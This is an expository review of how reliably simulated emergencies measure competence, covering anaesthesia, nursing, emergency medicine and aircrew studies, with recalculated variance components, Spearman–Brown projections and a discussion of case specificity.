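The study is best known for its estimate that, with two raters, more than 20 scenarios would be needed for a reliability of 0.7. Readers can check this estimate using the published variance components. Sinz and colleagues analysed the two pairs of scenarios separately, which gives four sets of results. The last two rows of the table were calculated with the formulas from the previous section.

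| | Toxicity and hyperthermia, behavioural | Toxicity and hyperthermia, technical | Toxicity and bleeding, behavioural | Toxicity and bleeding, technical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Subject variance | 1.10 | 1.01 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Subject-by-scenario variance | 2.14 | 1.93 | 1.21 | 1.14 |
| Subject-by-rater variance | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.49 |
| Residual | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.99 | 2.14 |
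| Coefficient, 2 scenarios and 2 raters | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Coefficient, 20 scenarios and 2 raters | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Reliability ceiling with 2 raters | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Scenarios needed for 0.7 with 2 raters | 10 | 18 | Out of reach | Out of reach |

None of the four columns supports "more than 20". The first pair of scenarios reaches 0.7 with 10 or 18 scenarios, and the second pair does not reach it with any number. The "more than 20" figure may come from averaging. At 20 scenarios, the average of the two pairs is 0.66 for behaviour and about 0.65 for technical performance, both just short of 0.7. Averaging the behavioural variance components instead gives 47 scenarios, or about 30 if the larger group is weighted more heavily.

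The article is also inconsistent about the reliability that more than 20 scenarios would achieve, giving 0.7 in the abstract and results but 0.8 in the discussion. With two raters, the behavioural score in the first pair would need 40 scenarios to reach 0.8, and the scores in the other three columns could not reach it.

### Why the ceiling is so low

The ceilings are low because the raters disagreed and the projection keeps the same two raters throughout. In the second pair, the subject-by-rater variance for behaviour (0.93) is larger than the variance between subjects (0.69), which means the two raters disagreed about which people were good.

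If a fresh pair of raters scored each scenario, reaching a coefficient of 0.7 would take only 8 scenarios for behaviour and 12 for technical performance. The article describes one projection as ten scenarios with one randomly selected rater for each and gives a coefficient of 0.61, but that is the figure for one rater scoring all ten. With a different rater for each scenario, it would be 0.77.

According to the abstract, more raters per scenario would have little effect, which is hard to reconcile with these components. With ten scenarios and one rater, the behavioural coefficient is 0.61 in the first pair and 0.37 in the second. Adding a second rater raises it to 0.70 and 0.52, while adding ten more scenarios raises it only to 0.66 and 0.40.

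### Why Spearman–Brown gives only nine

Putting the correlation of 0.21 into the Spearman–Brown formula would give a much more encouraging answer. Reaching a reliability of 0.7 would take (0.7 × 0.79) / (0.21 × 0.3) = 8.8, or nine scenarios.

The gap exists partly because the same raters scored both of a person's scenarios. If they liked the person's manner, both scores went up, and the resulting consistency counts as ability in the Spearman–Brown calculation.

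The correlation of 0.21 seems to pool two groups who took different scenarios. In the toxicity scenario, the first group averaged about 6.0 for behaviour and the second group 3.3. In their other scenario, the second group scored slightly higher than the first, at 6.0 against 5.6. Pooling the groups therefore lowers the correlation. The pooled correlations recalculated from the variance components and group averages are 0.21 and 0.22, the same as the published figures. Within each pair of scenarios, the components imply correlations of 0.34 and 0.40 for behaviour, and 0.36 and 0.25 for technical performance.

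So these specialists were somewhat more consistent than the headline correlation suggests, at least when the same two raters scored them. But correcting for the pooling makes the Spearman–Brown prediction worse. From correlations of 0.34 and 0.40, it would predict that five and four scenarios are enough, whereas the D study found that the first pair would need ten and that no number would be enough for the second.

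In the second pair, the difference between the two scenarios' average scores accounts for 45% of the variance in behavioural scores. Sinz and colleagues suggest that the toxicity scenario may have been unexpectedly hard because mannequins portray seizures unrealistically. But the first group did slightly better on the same scenario than on malignant hyperthermia. Chance in a sample of eight people, or harsher raters, would explain the low scores at least as well.

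### What eighteen people can establish

All these figures come from ten people in one analysis and eight in the other. For a correlation of 0.21 among eighteen people, an approximate 95% interval is −0.3 to 0.6. The subject variances are at least as uncertain. By the formula in the previous section, the standard error is about 1.4 for the behavioural estimate of 1.10 and about 1.2 for the estimate of 0.69.

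The ceiling of 0.60 is just as uncertain, because the subject-by-rater estimate behind it (0.93) has a standard error of 0.8. If the true value were 0.42, as in the first pair, 20 scenarios would be enough to reach 0.7. Noisy estimates from the same test could easily produce both results, that ten scenarios are enough and that the target is out of reach.

Sinz and colleagues acknowledge their small sample and hesitate to conclude that a high-stakes test of this kind is impractical. Their data suggest that two scenarios are far too few, since all four coefficients for that design are below 0.45. An examiner cannot determine from these data whether to plan for 10 scenarios or 50, and the figure of "more than 20" was not measured.

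### Nurses, emergency trainees and teams

Raters mattered even more in the study of eighteen nurses described earlier (O'Brien, 2014, *Competency Assessment in Nursing Using Simulation*). The three raters marked 41 items as satisfactory or not in each scenario. One passed the nurses on 82% to 86% of items, depending on the scenario, while another passed them on 58% to 66%.

The coefficient for ranking the nurses was 0.65, but the dependability coefficient was 0.50 because a nurse's score depended heavily on the rater. The dependability coefficient matters because the test is meant to decide whether a nurse meets a minimum standard. Raising it to 0.71 would take six scenarios with nine raters each, or nine scenarios with seven raters each.

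For ranking, three raters reach a coefficient of 0.72 with five scenarios. Two raters need eight scenarios to reach 0.7 and cannot reach 0.8 with any number of scenarios, because their maximum is 0.78. The nursing data also contradict Tavares's advice to prefer more stations to more raters. Five scenarios with two raters give a coefficient of 0.66, while ten scenarios with one rater give 0.59.

The most encouraging results come from emergency medicine trainees. Dagnone, Hall and colleagues (2016), in *Competency-based simulation assessment of resuscitation skills in emergency medicine postgraduate trainees*, tested 98 of them at five Canadian centres. Each trainee managed the same three seven-minute scenarios: acute heart failure, bleeding around the brain and stimulant overdose. Three raters from other centres scored the videos.

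At three of the centres, the D study projected coefficients of 0.83 to 0.91 for six scenarios and a single rater. At the other two, Toronto and Calgary, the projections ranged from 0.31 to 0.76, and adding scenarios improved them little, regardless of the number of raters. An examiner with data from only one centre could have concluded either that six scenarios were enough or that the test hardly worked, depending on the centre.

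SAFE-TeamS, a simulation-based test of team skills, had reliability coefficients of 0.6 to 0.7 with eight scenarios and two raters. Sinz and colleagues cite a study of junior anaesthesia trainees that reached 0.81 with seven fifteen-minute scenarios.

### The counts side by side

For studies with published variance components, the table gives the number of scenarios needed if two raters score every scenario. The SAFE-TeamS counts are Spearman–Brown projections from the published range, so they are probably too low. The counts for emergency trainees are for one rater.

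| Subjects | Design and reported coefficient | Scenarios for 0.7 | Scenarios for 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students and residents, first set (Boulet and colleagues) | 6 scenarios, 4 raters: 0.74 | 6 | 10 |
| Students and residents, second set (Boulet and colleagues) | 6 scenarios, 4 raters: 0.53 | 16 | 30 |
| Nurses (O'Brien) | 3 scenarios, 3 raters: 0.65 | 8 | Out of reach |
| Emergency trainees, three centres (Dagnone and colleagues) | Projected for 6 scenarios, 1 rater: 0.83 to 0.91 | 6 or fewer | 6 or fewer |
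| Emergency trainees, two centres (Dagnone and colleagues) | Projected for various designs: 0.31 to 0.76 | Unclear | Not reached |
| Team skills (SAFE-TeamS) | 8 scenarios, 2 raters: 0.6 to 0.7 | 8 to 13 | 14 to 22 |
| Anaesthesiologists, toxicity and hyperthermia (Sinz and colleagues) | 2 scenarios, 2 raters: 0.43 behavioural, 0.41 technical | 10 behavioural, 18 technical | 40 behavioural, technical out of reach |
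| Anaesthesiologists, toxicity and bleeding (Sinz and colleagues) | 2 scenarios, 2 raters: 0.34 behavioural, 0.27 technical | Out of reach | Out of reach |

These are counts for ranking people, and a test with a fixed pass mark would usually need more.

### Why the counts differ

Much of the disagreement probably comes from who took the test. The two sets of scenarios in the study by Boulet and colleagues were about equally precise, with standard errors of 5.6 and 5.1 percentage points. But the estimated standard deviation of underlying ability was 9.4 points in the first group and only 5.4 in the second. If the second group had been as varied as the first, its coefficient would have been 0.77 instead of 0.53 with the same scenarios and scoring.

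Dagnone and colleagues give the same explanation for Toronto and Calgary, where they think the trainees were too alike. Across the whole study, trainees ranged from first year to fifth, and the senior ones scored clearly higher. An examiner comparing specialists with one another will probably need more scenarios.

Surgical simulation shows a similar trend. *Reliable Assessment of Surgical Technical Skills Is Dependent on Context* (2020) pooled 3,574 assessments of simulated ear surgery. Reaching a reliability coefficient above 0.8 took five observations for medical students, seven for residents and eight for experienced surgeons.

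A scenario also has to reveal differences between the people being tested. *The Reliability of the Resuscitation Assessment Tool (RAT)* reports on ten residents who each managed three emergencies in children. Senior residents outscored juniors 4.2 to 3.2 when the child had an inflamed heart muscle. The gap was only 0.13 points in the cardiac arrest and 0.06 in septic shock, where both groups averaged about 4.5. An exam made up of scenarios like the septic shock case would barely distinguish senior residents from juniors.

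Scoring explains more of the differences than the articles suggest. Sinz and colleagues describe their specialists' performance as highly context-specific, but it was no more so than the students' when measured relative to the differences between people. The subject-by-scenario variance was 1.8 to 2.3 times the subject variance across the four analyses by Sinz and colleagues, compared with 1.9 and 4.8 times in the study by Boulet and colleagues.

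The two studies differ much more in how far raters favoured particular people. The ratio of subject-by-rater variance to subject variance was 0.07 and 0.12 for the students and residents, and between 0.4 and 1.3 for the anaesthesiologists. The students' raters ticked off actions from a list. The anaesthesiologists' raters had to give a long and complicated performance a single score from 1 to 9, which leaves more room for personal taste. A checklist may miss some of what distinguishes a good specialist, so the more reliable scores could be somewhat less valid.

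The nurses' scores varied least from scenario to scenario, with a subject-by-scenario variance 0.8 times the subject variance, possibly because the raters used the same 41 items for every patient. Many of these items, such as infection control and record-keeping, have little to do with the patient's illness. A nurse who keeps poor records for a patient with diabetes probably keeps poor records for one with a fracture.

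The effect of scenario length is harder to judge, because no study in the table varied length alone. By Spearman–Brown, a single fifteen-minute scenario for the junior anaesthesia trainees had a reliability of about 0.38. A single five-minute scenario in the study by Boulet and colleagues had a reliability of 0.33 in the first set and 0.16 in the second. Three five-minute scenarios would give about 0.60 in the first set, well above the single long scenario, but only about 0.36 in the second, roughly the same as the long one. This comparison is only rough, because the figures come from different people and scoring methods.

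Breadth of content matters too. The surgical assessments all concerned operations on the same part of the skull, so five observations there show how well somebody does that kind of operation. The ten scenarios for students and residents ranged from a broken thigh bone to heart block. An examiner who tested only cardiac emergencies, for example, could use fewer scenarios, but the score would be narrower. Even then, fewer scenarios might not be enough, because Vu and Barrows reported that performance varies between patients with the same disease.

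## Consistency across simulated flights

A medical exam can include several emergencies, but an airline usually judges a crew on one long simulated flight. Researchers need the same crews to fly at least two flights to find out whether a crew would get a similar grade on another flight. Brannick, Prince and colleagues (1995), in *The Measurement of Team Process*, put 51 military aircrews through two simulated missions and had independent judges rate the same six teamwork skills in both.

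An earlier conference paper, *Team Process Measurement and Implications for Training*, appears to describe the same crews. It lists the six skills as leadership, assertiveness, decision-making, situation awareness (knowing what is happening to the aircraft and around it), communication and adaptability. The pilots were students and instructors.

### The same skill on a different mission

Brannick and colleagues used a multitrait-multimethod comparison, a technique Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske described in 1959. The traits are the qualities the test should measure, here the six skills. A method is any condition of measurement that should not affect the scores, such as who does the rating. A test has convergent validity if scores for the same trait agree across methods, and it also has discriminant validity if those scores agree more closely with each other than with scores for other traits.

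The researchers made this comparison twice. They first treated the judges as the methods, and both kinds of validity were good. For example, the judges agreed about how well a crew communicated and could tell its communication apart from its leadership.

In the second analysis, the two missions were the methods. Six skills on two missions give each crew 12 scores, which form 66 pairs.

| Pair of scores | Number of pairs | What a high correlation would suggest |
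|---|---|---|
| Same skill, different missions | 6 | The skill carries over from one mission to the next |
| Different skills, same mission | 30 | The crew had a good or bad mission overall, or the judges formed one general impression |
| Different skills, different missions | 30 | Some crews are better than others at everything |

If leadership and the other skills are lasting qualities of a crew, the six correlations in the first row should be high. Brannick and colleagues found poor convergent validity across missions, so a crew's leadership rating on one mission only weakly predicted its rating on the other. They concluded that judges can rate these behaviours validly, but "multiple observations are necessary" to assess a particular team with any accuracy.

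The ratings contained some signal, since they correlated with how effectively the crews carried out the mission, and some of them distinguished instructors from students. But they matched poorly between missions, even though including both students and instructors in the group should have raised the reliability.

The missions may be part of the problem. Prince, Brannick and colleagues (1997), in *The Measurement of Team Process Behavior in the Cockpit*, list two special difficulties in this kind of testing: designing equivalent scenarios, and giving crews enough opportunity to show the behaviour that judges rate. For instance, if nothing on a mission calls for a junior pilot to challenge the captain, the judges have little evidence for rating assertiveness.

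The conference paper is more positive than the journal article, reporting convergent and discriminant validity across the two tasks, along with "some method bias". One possible reason for the difference is that convergent validity has no fixed threshold. With 51 crews, a correlation of 0.28 differs significantly from zero, and a researcher could fairly call that evidence of convergence. One mission would still be a poor basis for judging a single crew, because by the Spearman–Brown formula an examiner would need six missions to reach a reliability of 0.7.

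Another 41 crews, all military aviators with little experience, flew one scenario in a full simulator and a different one in a simpler trainer. In the simulator, instructors and observers rated each team's situation awareness, and in the trainer, the crews answered questions about the flight. The two scores correlated at 0.43, which is higher than most of the medical figures.

The measuring technique changed along with the scenario, which probably lowered the correlation. On the other hand, the comparison covers only one skill. The correlation's approximate 95% interval is 0.14 to 0.65, so a reliability of 0.7 could take anywhere from 15 scenarios at the low end to 2 at the high end.

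### Eleven event sets in one flight

Airlines collect many more ratings within a flight than across flights. George Mason University's *Scientific Evaluation of Aircrew Performance*, published by the FAA, gives reliability figures from three years of research at a regional airline and a major one. Most of these figures measure internal consistency, or how closely the ratings of the same crew or pilot agree with one another.

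The last column of the table is a calculation and does not appear in the source. It runs the Spearman–Brown formula backwards, from the reliability R of n ratings to the reliability r of one:

r = R / (n − (n − 1)R)

For crew resource management, this gives 0.75 / (11 − 7.5) = 0.21.

| What the evaluators rated | Number of ratings | Published internal consistency | Calculated reliability of one rating |
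|---|---|---|---|
| Crew resource management, one overall rating per event set, regional airline | 11 | 0.75 | 0.21 |
| Technical performance, two overall ratings per event set, regional airline | 22 | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Crew resource management, ratings of separate topics, major airline | 20 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Separate manoeuvres by the pilot at the controls, regional airline | 10 | 0.78 | 0.26 |

Airlines have worried more about measuring teamwork fairly than about measuring technical flying. Researchers at George Mason University argue from these figures that evaluators can measure both with about the same consistency. At the regional airline, technical performance was, if anything, less consistent than teamwork. A single event set has a calculated reliability of only 0.15, even when its two technical ratings are combined.

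Taken at face value, a reliability of 0.21 means that 9 event sets are enough to reach 0.7 and 15 are enough to reach 0.8. Sinz and colleagues found the same value for the correlation between emergencies in anaesthesiologists' behaviour. The match is a coincidence and should not reassure anyone, because the anaesthesiologists handled two unrelated emergencies, while the airline crews faced their event sets during the same flight.

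### Why event sets are not separate scenarios

All eleven event sets share a crew, a session and normally an evaluator. If the captain slept badly, all eleven ratings may be lower, and the calculation counts this as a consistent lack of ability. The same happens if the evaluator dislikes the crew.

In *The Reliability of Instructor Evaluations of Crew Performance* (Brannick, Prince and Salas, 2002), two instructors rated 45 helicopter crews on a single mission. Ratings of general skills such as decision-making were highly consistent with one another, even though the two instructors agreed poorly. Some of that consistency therefore probably came from each instructor's overall impression of the crew. But when the instructors rated how a crew handled particular events, such as icing, both agreement and consistency were high, so impressions are unlikely to explain all the consistency between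 event sets.

Dismukes, in *Issues in Evaluating Crew Performance in Line Oriented Evaluation*, asks whether a first officer who is suitably assertive with one captain will be so with others. The captain is another condition that stays the same through all eleven event sets, which matters if the airline wants to grade the first officer rather than the pair.

Events also affect one another. ATA's *Line Operational Simulations* (1994), a design guide from the US airlines' trade association, recommends complex events, whose consequences a checklist cannot remove and the crew must keep managing. A crew that chooses a poor diversion airport may have a harder approach and a more hurried landing, and so get three low ratings for one bad decision. A crew that chooses well may never face those difficulties, so the two crews are rated on different tasks.

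Suppose, as an invented example, that half of the 0.21 comes from lasting ability and half from the day, the evaluator and the particular flight. The average over eleven event sets would then have a reliability of about 0.38, instead of 0.75, for predicting a different flight with a different evaluator. Adding more event sets to the same flight could never raise it above 0.5. The airline would need four separate flights, each with eleven event sets, to reach 0.7.

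Some features of these tests could instead make measured consistency too low. The ATA guide has evaluators concentrate on a few skills in each event set, so scores on two event sets may differ because the sets test different skills. Baker and Dismukes note that grading forms often require a written explanation for very high or low grades, which may lead instructors to give middling grades that hide real differences. Crews in an airline's regular checks are also already qualified, so they may not differ much. A figure of 0.21 could therefore understate the consistency of some narrower skill, but it probably overstates how well one event set predicts performance on a different flight.

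### Practised and unexpected emergencies

Pilots rehearse certain emergencies repeatedly. In 2013, the NASA research psychologist Steve Casner and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams published an experiment on whether that practice carries over to less predictable versions. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a summary from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, reports that all eighteen active Boeing 747 pilots in the experiment responded correctly when they first met simulated emergencies in the form they knew from training. When the same emergencies arose in unfamiliar circumstances, the pilots frequently struggled or made critical errors.

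So a pilot's perfect response to a rehearsed emergency is weak evidence of how they will cope with an unfamiliar version of it. Geven attributes this to routine drills, in which pilots already know what is coming and so don't have to recognise the emergency.

The experiment does not show whether the pilots' ranking would change from one unexpected emergency to the next. A harder version can lower everyone's score without changing their order, and the familiar version produced no ranking because all eighteen pilots got it right. An examiner who used only familiar emergencies would pass them all without learning which of them would do better in an unexpected one.

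A later experiment at Delft University of Technology tested whether more varied practice helps. Twenty airline pilots flew a simulated light twin-propeller aircraft, a type few of them flew regularly. They practised 14 short runs with an engine or rudder failure, which taught them to control an aircraft whose engines pull unevenly.

Ten pilots knew which failure was coming and repeated each kind of run before moving on to the next. The other ten faced alternating kinds of failure, with varied timing, wind and affected side. They also had no warning of what would fail in the first run of each pair.

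All twenty pilots then faced a new combination of malfunctions, in which one engine gradually lost more than half its thrust during take-off and the rudder later lost most of its effect. Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable practice. Four of the pilots with predictable practice lost control in flight.

The advantage did not extend to another test, in which the airspeed indicator showed a speed that fell further and further below the true one. This fault has nothing to do with uneven thrust. The pilots with varied practice took 118 seconds on average to identify it and the others took 136, a difference that could easily be due to chance in groups this small. Varied practice seems to have improved the pilots' grasp of one principle without making them better at emergencies in general.

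That result is about training, and the pilots practised for only about thirty minutes and were tested soon afterwards. It compares the averages of two groups, so it does not show whether the best pilot in one test was also among the best in the other. It does suggest that two equally able pilots may get different grades because one happened to train on something similar to the test. Examiners cannot separate that luck from ability using a score from a single scenario.

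### What aviation borrowed from managerial assessment

Employers had seen the same pattern in assessment centres, where candidates for management jobs do several exercises, such as group discussions and one-to-one meetings, and assessors rate the same skills in each. Lievens (2002), in *Trying to Understand the Different Pieces of the Construct Validity Puzzle*, reports that ratings of different skills in one exercise usually correlate highly, while ratings of one skill in different exercises correlate poorly. In Fleenor's *Constructs and developmental assessment centers*, for example, the ratings of 102 public sector managers grouped by exercise and not by skill. Lievens had psychologists, managers and students rate filmed candidates whose performances were designed to be either consistent or inconsistent, and concluded that poor design and unreliable assessors contribute to the pattern,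 but that real differences in how candidates perform from exercise to exercise contribute most. However, Hoffman, Melchers and colleagues (2011), in *Exercises and Dimensions Are the Currency of Assessment Centers*, found that skills, exercises and a general level of performance all contributed to four sets of ratings, though the contributions of skills and exercises varied widely.

Aviation researchers turned to assessment-centre research because they had little of their own. *Improving the Construct Validity of Line Operational Simulation (LOS) Ratings* offers airlines guidelines for measuring what they intend to measure, but most of those guidelines had been tried only in assessment centres, and the aviation data came from a handful of samples. Borrowing seems sensible for the design of rating forms, but the size of the exercise effect may not be the same in simulated flights, because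 handling an engine failure is very different from taking part in a group discussion.

### How much less evidence there is than in medicine

The aviation figures allow only rough Spearman–Brown estimates because they lack variance components like those from the medical studies. George Mason University's table also omits the number of crews, so there is no way to put an interval around its 0.75.

Dismukes observed in 1999 that most research on the reliability of these simulated flights had asked whether two raters would give the same rating. He wanted to know whether a crew would show the same level of decision-making in several scenarios built to test it, and said this question needed considerably more research. The answer matters because an airline that compares this year's grades with last year's is assuming that two different flights measure the same thing.

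Even comparisons between groups may depend on the test. *Evaluation of Aircraft Pilot Team Performance* reports on seventy pilots from two fleets who flew a set of separate manoeuvres and a full simulated flight. The fleets did equally well on the manoeuvres but differed on the flight. The two fleets' evaluators gave different weight to the first officer's performance, which may explain some of the difference.

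Data are scarce partly because the studies need so much instructor time. Dismukes estimated that answering some of these questions would take about 30 hours from each of 50 instructors, which is more than most airlines could spare. He suggested that several organisations collaborate on one large study, and that researchers make more use of military crews.

A rough calculation supports the case for a large study. If the true correlation between missions is 0.21, a study of 51 crews on two missions estimates it with a standard error of about 0.14, too imprecise to rule out zero. If each crew flew four missions, the standard error would fall to about 0.07. Even then, the number of missions needed for a reliability of 0.7 could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 35.

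## Why performance changes from one scenario to the next

The medical and aviation figures measure how much a doctor's or crew's performance varies from one emergency to the next, but they don't explain why. Researchers have proposed four main explanations, and each suggests a different way to improve a test. In the table, a scored decision is a single question or action with its own mark, such as giving adrenaline (medical researchers usually call it an item).

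| Explanation | What should happen if it is right | What the examiner should add |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects know some content better than other content | Scores match when a subject meets the same problem again, even weeks later | More scenarios, covering more problems |
| Subjects vary from one occasion to another | Scores on the same problem differ between days | More sessions |
| Single decisions are noisy | Marks vary a great deal even among decisions within one scenario | More scored decisions in each scenario |
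| The test measures poorly | Scores become more consistent when raters, checklists or actors improve | Better scoring and better scenarios |

All four can be partly true at once. A junior doctor may know little about malignant hyperthermia, have slept badly and be scored by a careless rater.

### The same problem twice

Elstein and his colleagues had attributed case specificity mainly to knowledge. In 1985, Norman and colleagues tested that idea on residents and clinical clerks (medical students working on the wards), who saw a series of simulated patients. Three of the four scores correlated poorly even when the same problem came up twice. A resident's success in diagnosing one actor barely predicted their success with a second actor playing the same case (kappa = 0.12, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The resident presumably knew about as much about the disease both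 times, so gaps in knowledge cannot explain most of that inconsistency.

Later evidence gives more support to the knowledge explanation. Rethans and Saebu (1997), in *Do general practitioners act consistently in real practice*, sent actors unannounced to family doctors in Trondheim, Norway. The doctors had agreed to this a year earlier without knowing when the visits would happen or what the complaint would be. Two women aged 69 and 70 played the same patient with angina, and each doctor saw one of them in March and the other in May. One doctor spotted the actor, which left 23 doctors in the study.

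As a group, the doctors carried out about 16 of the guideline's actions on each visit, but an individual doctor's count typically changed by about three between visits. The correlation between the two visits, roughly calculated from the published quartiles, is about 0.5. Scores were not consistently higher with either actor, and they did not depend on whether the visit was before or after lunch.

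Rethans and Saebu also cite higher figures from examinations. The correlation was 0.60 when students and specialists met the same problem twice, and between 0.66 and 0.88 when students repeated the same station. The participants knew they were being tested and may have recognised the repeat, which could have led them to do the same things again.

Suppose scores correlate at 0.5 when doctors repeat the same scenario on another day and at 0.2 when they do a different scenario, which is about what Sinz and colleagues found for anaesthesiologists. Lasting ability would then account for 20% of the variance in single-scenario scores, and lasting strengths and weaknesses on particular scenarios for another 30%. The remaining 50% would not carry over to a second attempt. The two correlations come from different doctors doing different things, so the split is only illustrative, but it suggests that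 knowledge and inconsistency could both explain much of the variation.

### Two tracings of the same heart problem

Another way to test the knowledge explanation is to give people several examples of the same disease. Solomon and Ferenchick did this in *Sources of Measurement Error in an ECG Examination*, in which third-year students at Michigan State University interpreted electrocardiograms (ECGs), tracings of the heart's electrical activity.

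They hoped that knowledge would explain why scores changed from one heart problem to the next. Their exam already covered most of the problems that students were expected to recognise. If a student could always read atrial fibrillation but never heart block, the exam would test both, so the difference between the two scores would not count as error and the exam would be more reliable than it looked.

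To find out, they gave 92 students two tracings for each of four heart problems, plus two normal ones. The variance from students doing better on some heart problems than on others was 0.03, compared with 3.35 from students doing better on some tracings than on others within the same problem. The first estimate has a standard error of 0.17, but even two standard errors higher it would be about a ninth of the second.

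These components imply a correlation of 0.08 between a student's scores on two tracings of the same problem, and 0.07 for tracings of two different problems. So knowing that a student had read one example correctly barely helped predict whether they would read the next one correctly. Solomon and Ferenchick called the result puzzling because the teachers had taken care to find classic examples of each problem.

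The study is strong evidence against one version of the knowledge explanation, in which students either know a diagnosis or don't. But each student read each tracing only once, so the 3.35 also includes guesses and slips. A student who misread a tracing might have had lasting trouble with it, or might have read it correctly the following week.

### Decisions within a case

In *How specific is case specificity?*, Norman, Bordage and colleagues (2006) studied performance within individual cases, using three Canadian examinations taken by 6,342 graduating medical students. Each examination had about 35 short written cases, and each case had one or more questions about the key steps in gathering information, making a diagnosis or managing the patient.

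Students' performance varied more from question to question (variance 0.1106) than from case to case (0.0195). Questions within cases accounted for about 80% of the error, so much of what people had called case specificity was specific to the question.

For a fixed amount of testing time, the number of questions per case made only a small difference to reliability, which was 0.541 with one question per case and peaked at 0.579 with two or three. By the Spearman–Brown formula, even a test with two or three questions per case would have to be 2.9 times as long to reach a reliability of 0.8.

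The gain is small because each extra question takes time that could have gone to a new case. If setting up a new case takes c times as long as answering one more question, the best number of questions per case is

k = √(c × question variance / case variance)

In the Canadian exams, the ratio of the two variances is 5.7. If a new case takes as long as one question, so that c is 1, the formula gives 2.4 questions per case, in line with the published result. In a simulator c is much larger, because staff must reset the mannequin and brief the next subject, while marking one more action takes seconds. The formula therefore gives a large number of actions to mark in each emergency, and most checklists already include many.

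Adding items to a checklist improves reliability less once the checklist is long. Park, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Acceptability of the 8-case objective structured clinical examination of medical students*, studied a Korean exam that had been reduced from twelve cases to eight. Over four days, 439 students took the exam, spending twelve minutes at each station, where an examiner marked about twenty actions. The generalizability coefficient, a measure of reliability, was between 0.69 and 0.71, depending on the day.

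In Park and colleagues' study, the student-by-case component, which measures how much students' relative performance changes from case to case, was 2.6% of the variance on the first day. That was 1.8 times the variance between students. The corresponding ratio was 1.9 in Boulet and colleagues' first set of simulated emergencies. Park and colleagues found that cases accounted for at most 2% of the variance, and concluded that adding actions would improve reliability more than adding cases. But that 2% reflects only differences in case difficulty, which do not affect how students rank.

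The student-by-action component looks far more important, at 42.6%. However, the examiners averaged it over 163 actions, and the student-by-case component over only eight cases. Cases therefore contributed more error to the final score (2.60/8 = 0.33) than actions did (42.58/163 = 0.26). Using the same components, the coefficient for other designs would be:

| Cases | Actions marked in total | Generalizability coefficient |
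|---|---|---|
| 8 | 163 | 0.71 |
| 8 | 326 | 0.76 |
| 16 | 163 | 0.77 |
| 16 | 326 | 0.83 |

Spreading the original 163 actions over sixteen cases would improve reliability slightly more than keeping the original eight cases and doubling the number of actions. With eight cases, the reliability coefficient could not exceed 0.82, however long the checklists were.

Results from written questions may also not carry over to live simulation. A student who misses one question about a written case can still get the next one right, but a doctor who misses the diagnosis early in a simulated emergency may also give the wrong drug and call for help too late. Marks within a live scenario therefore tend to rise and fall together. Actors or mannequins, and raters, can also affect one scenario more than another. The Canadian result is probably a good guide to written exams, but I expect cases to matter more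 in a simulator.

### Poor measurement

Kreiter and Bergus (2007), in *Case Specificity*, suggest that the variation in performance between cases may be an artefact of measurement. Repeated, reasonably careful ruler measurements of the same thumb cluster closely, but measurements of a student's clinical skill scatter much more when each uses a different station, because clinical skill is harder to define and checklists capture it imperfectly. Test designers treat this scatter as error, but Kreiter and Bergus point out that cognitive psychologists have used it as evidence for theories of how doctors think.

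A low correlation between two scenarios doesn't prove anything about the mind, since bad measurement would produce it too. But pure noise should lower the correlation between two attempts at the same scenario just as much. Apart from the 1985 experiment, the repeated-case studies found correlations of roughly 0.5 to 0.88, well above the usual figures for different scenarios. Part of a subject's performance therefore seems to be specific to the scenario and to persist across attempts.

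Better marking has not removed the problem either. After their first study, Solomon and Ferenchick rewrote the marking rules to deal with answers that were clearly wrong. The variance associated with raters fell from about 0.6 to 0.3, but the student-by-tracing variance went from 2.40 to 2.71. In the study by Boulet and colleagues, the raters agreed almost perfectly, yet the subjects still performed inconsistently. Other parts of the measurement, such as a confusing actor or a badly chosen checklist, could still be causing the inconsistency.

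On hospital wards, raters can affect scores more than cases do. Kreiter, Wilson and colleagues (2016), in *Examining rater and occasion influences in observational assessments*, analysed end-of-shift ratings of 299 students in emergency medicine. Three teachers each rated every student on two shifts. Differences between students accounted for 23% of the variance, differences between a student's raters for 59%, and everything that changed from one shift to the next, including the patients, for 18%.

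Kreiter and colleagues conclude that case specificity cannot explain the low correlations between these ratings. Their conclusion seems correct for ward ratings, but it is weak evidence about simulated emergencies. A teacher who rates a whole shift has probably seen the student with several patients, which averages out some of the differences between cases. The teacher may also remember their earlier opinion of the student.

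### How much chance alone can produce

In *Why assessment in medical education needs a solid foundation*, Schauber, Hecht and Nouns (2018) ask how much unexplained variance to expect in a test. They simulated exams in which 300 students answered 100 questions. Each student had a single ability, and the chance of a right answer depended only on that ability and the difficulty of the question, not on the topic or the day.

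Across 5,000 simulated exams, differences between students accounted for 2.5% of the variance on average, differences between questions for 25% and the residual for 72.5%. Researchers would normally take that pattern as a sign of case specificity. It arises here because a student with a 74% chance of success, the average in these exams, still gets each question either right or wrong. A single answer is therefore a very noisy measure of ability, but 100 answers together give a respectable reliability of 2.5/(2.5 + 0.725) = 0.78.

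Chance should matter less in an emergency scored on many actions. Suppose a checklist has twenty equally difficult actions and chance decides each one separately, again with a 74% success rate. A subject's score on one scenario would typically differ from their own average by about 10 percentage points. In Boulet and colleagues' first set, the standard error of 5.6 points for six scenarios implies a standard error of about 14 points for one. Chance of this kind could then produce roughly half of the error variance, and something else must produce the rest.

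Schauber and colleagues recommend item response theory, a family of models that estimate each subject's probability of success on each question. Researchers can test whether a model with one ability or a model with several fits the data better. This is more informative than labelling all the unexplained variance "case specificity". The simplest of these models may work with about 100 subjects, which is still more than most studies of simulated emergencies have had.

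### Skills that carry over

*The impact of case specificity and generalisable skills on clinical performance* (Wimmers and Fung, 2008) compared several models in this way. It used data from 350 third-year students, who each met five cases and received separate scores for taking a history, examining the patient and communicating. The logic resembles that of Brannick and colleagues' study of aircrews, with skills as the traits and cases as the methods.

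The best model included both general skills and case-specific knowledge, and general skills accounted for half the explained variance. Correlations between cases can still be low, because explained variance excludes noise. If the model explains 40% of the variance, for example, general skills account for only 20% of the total.

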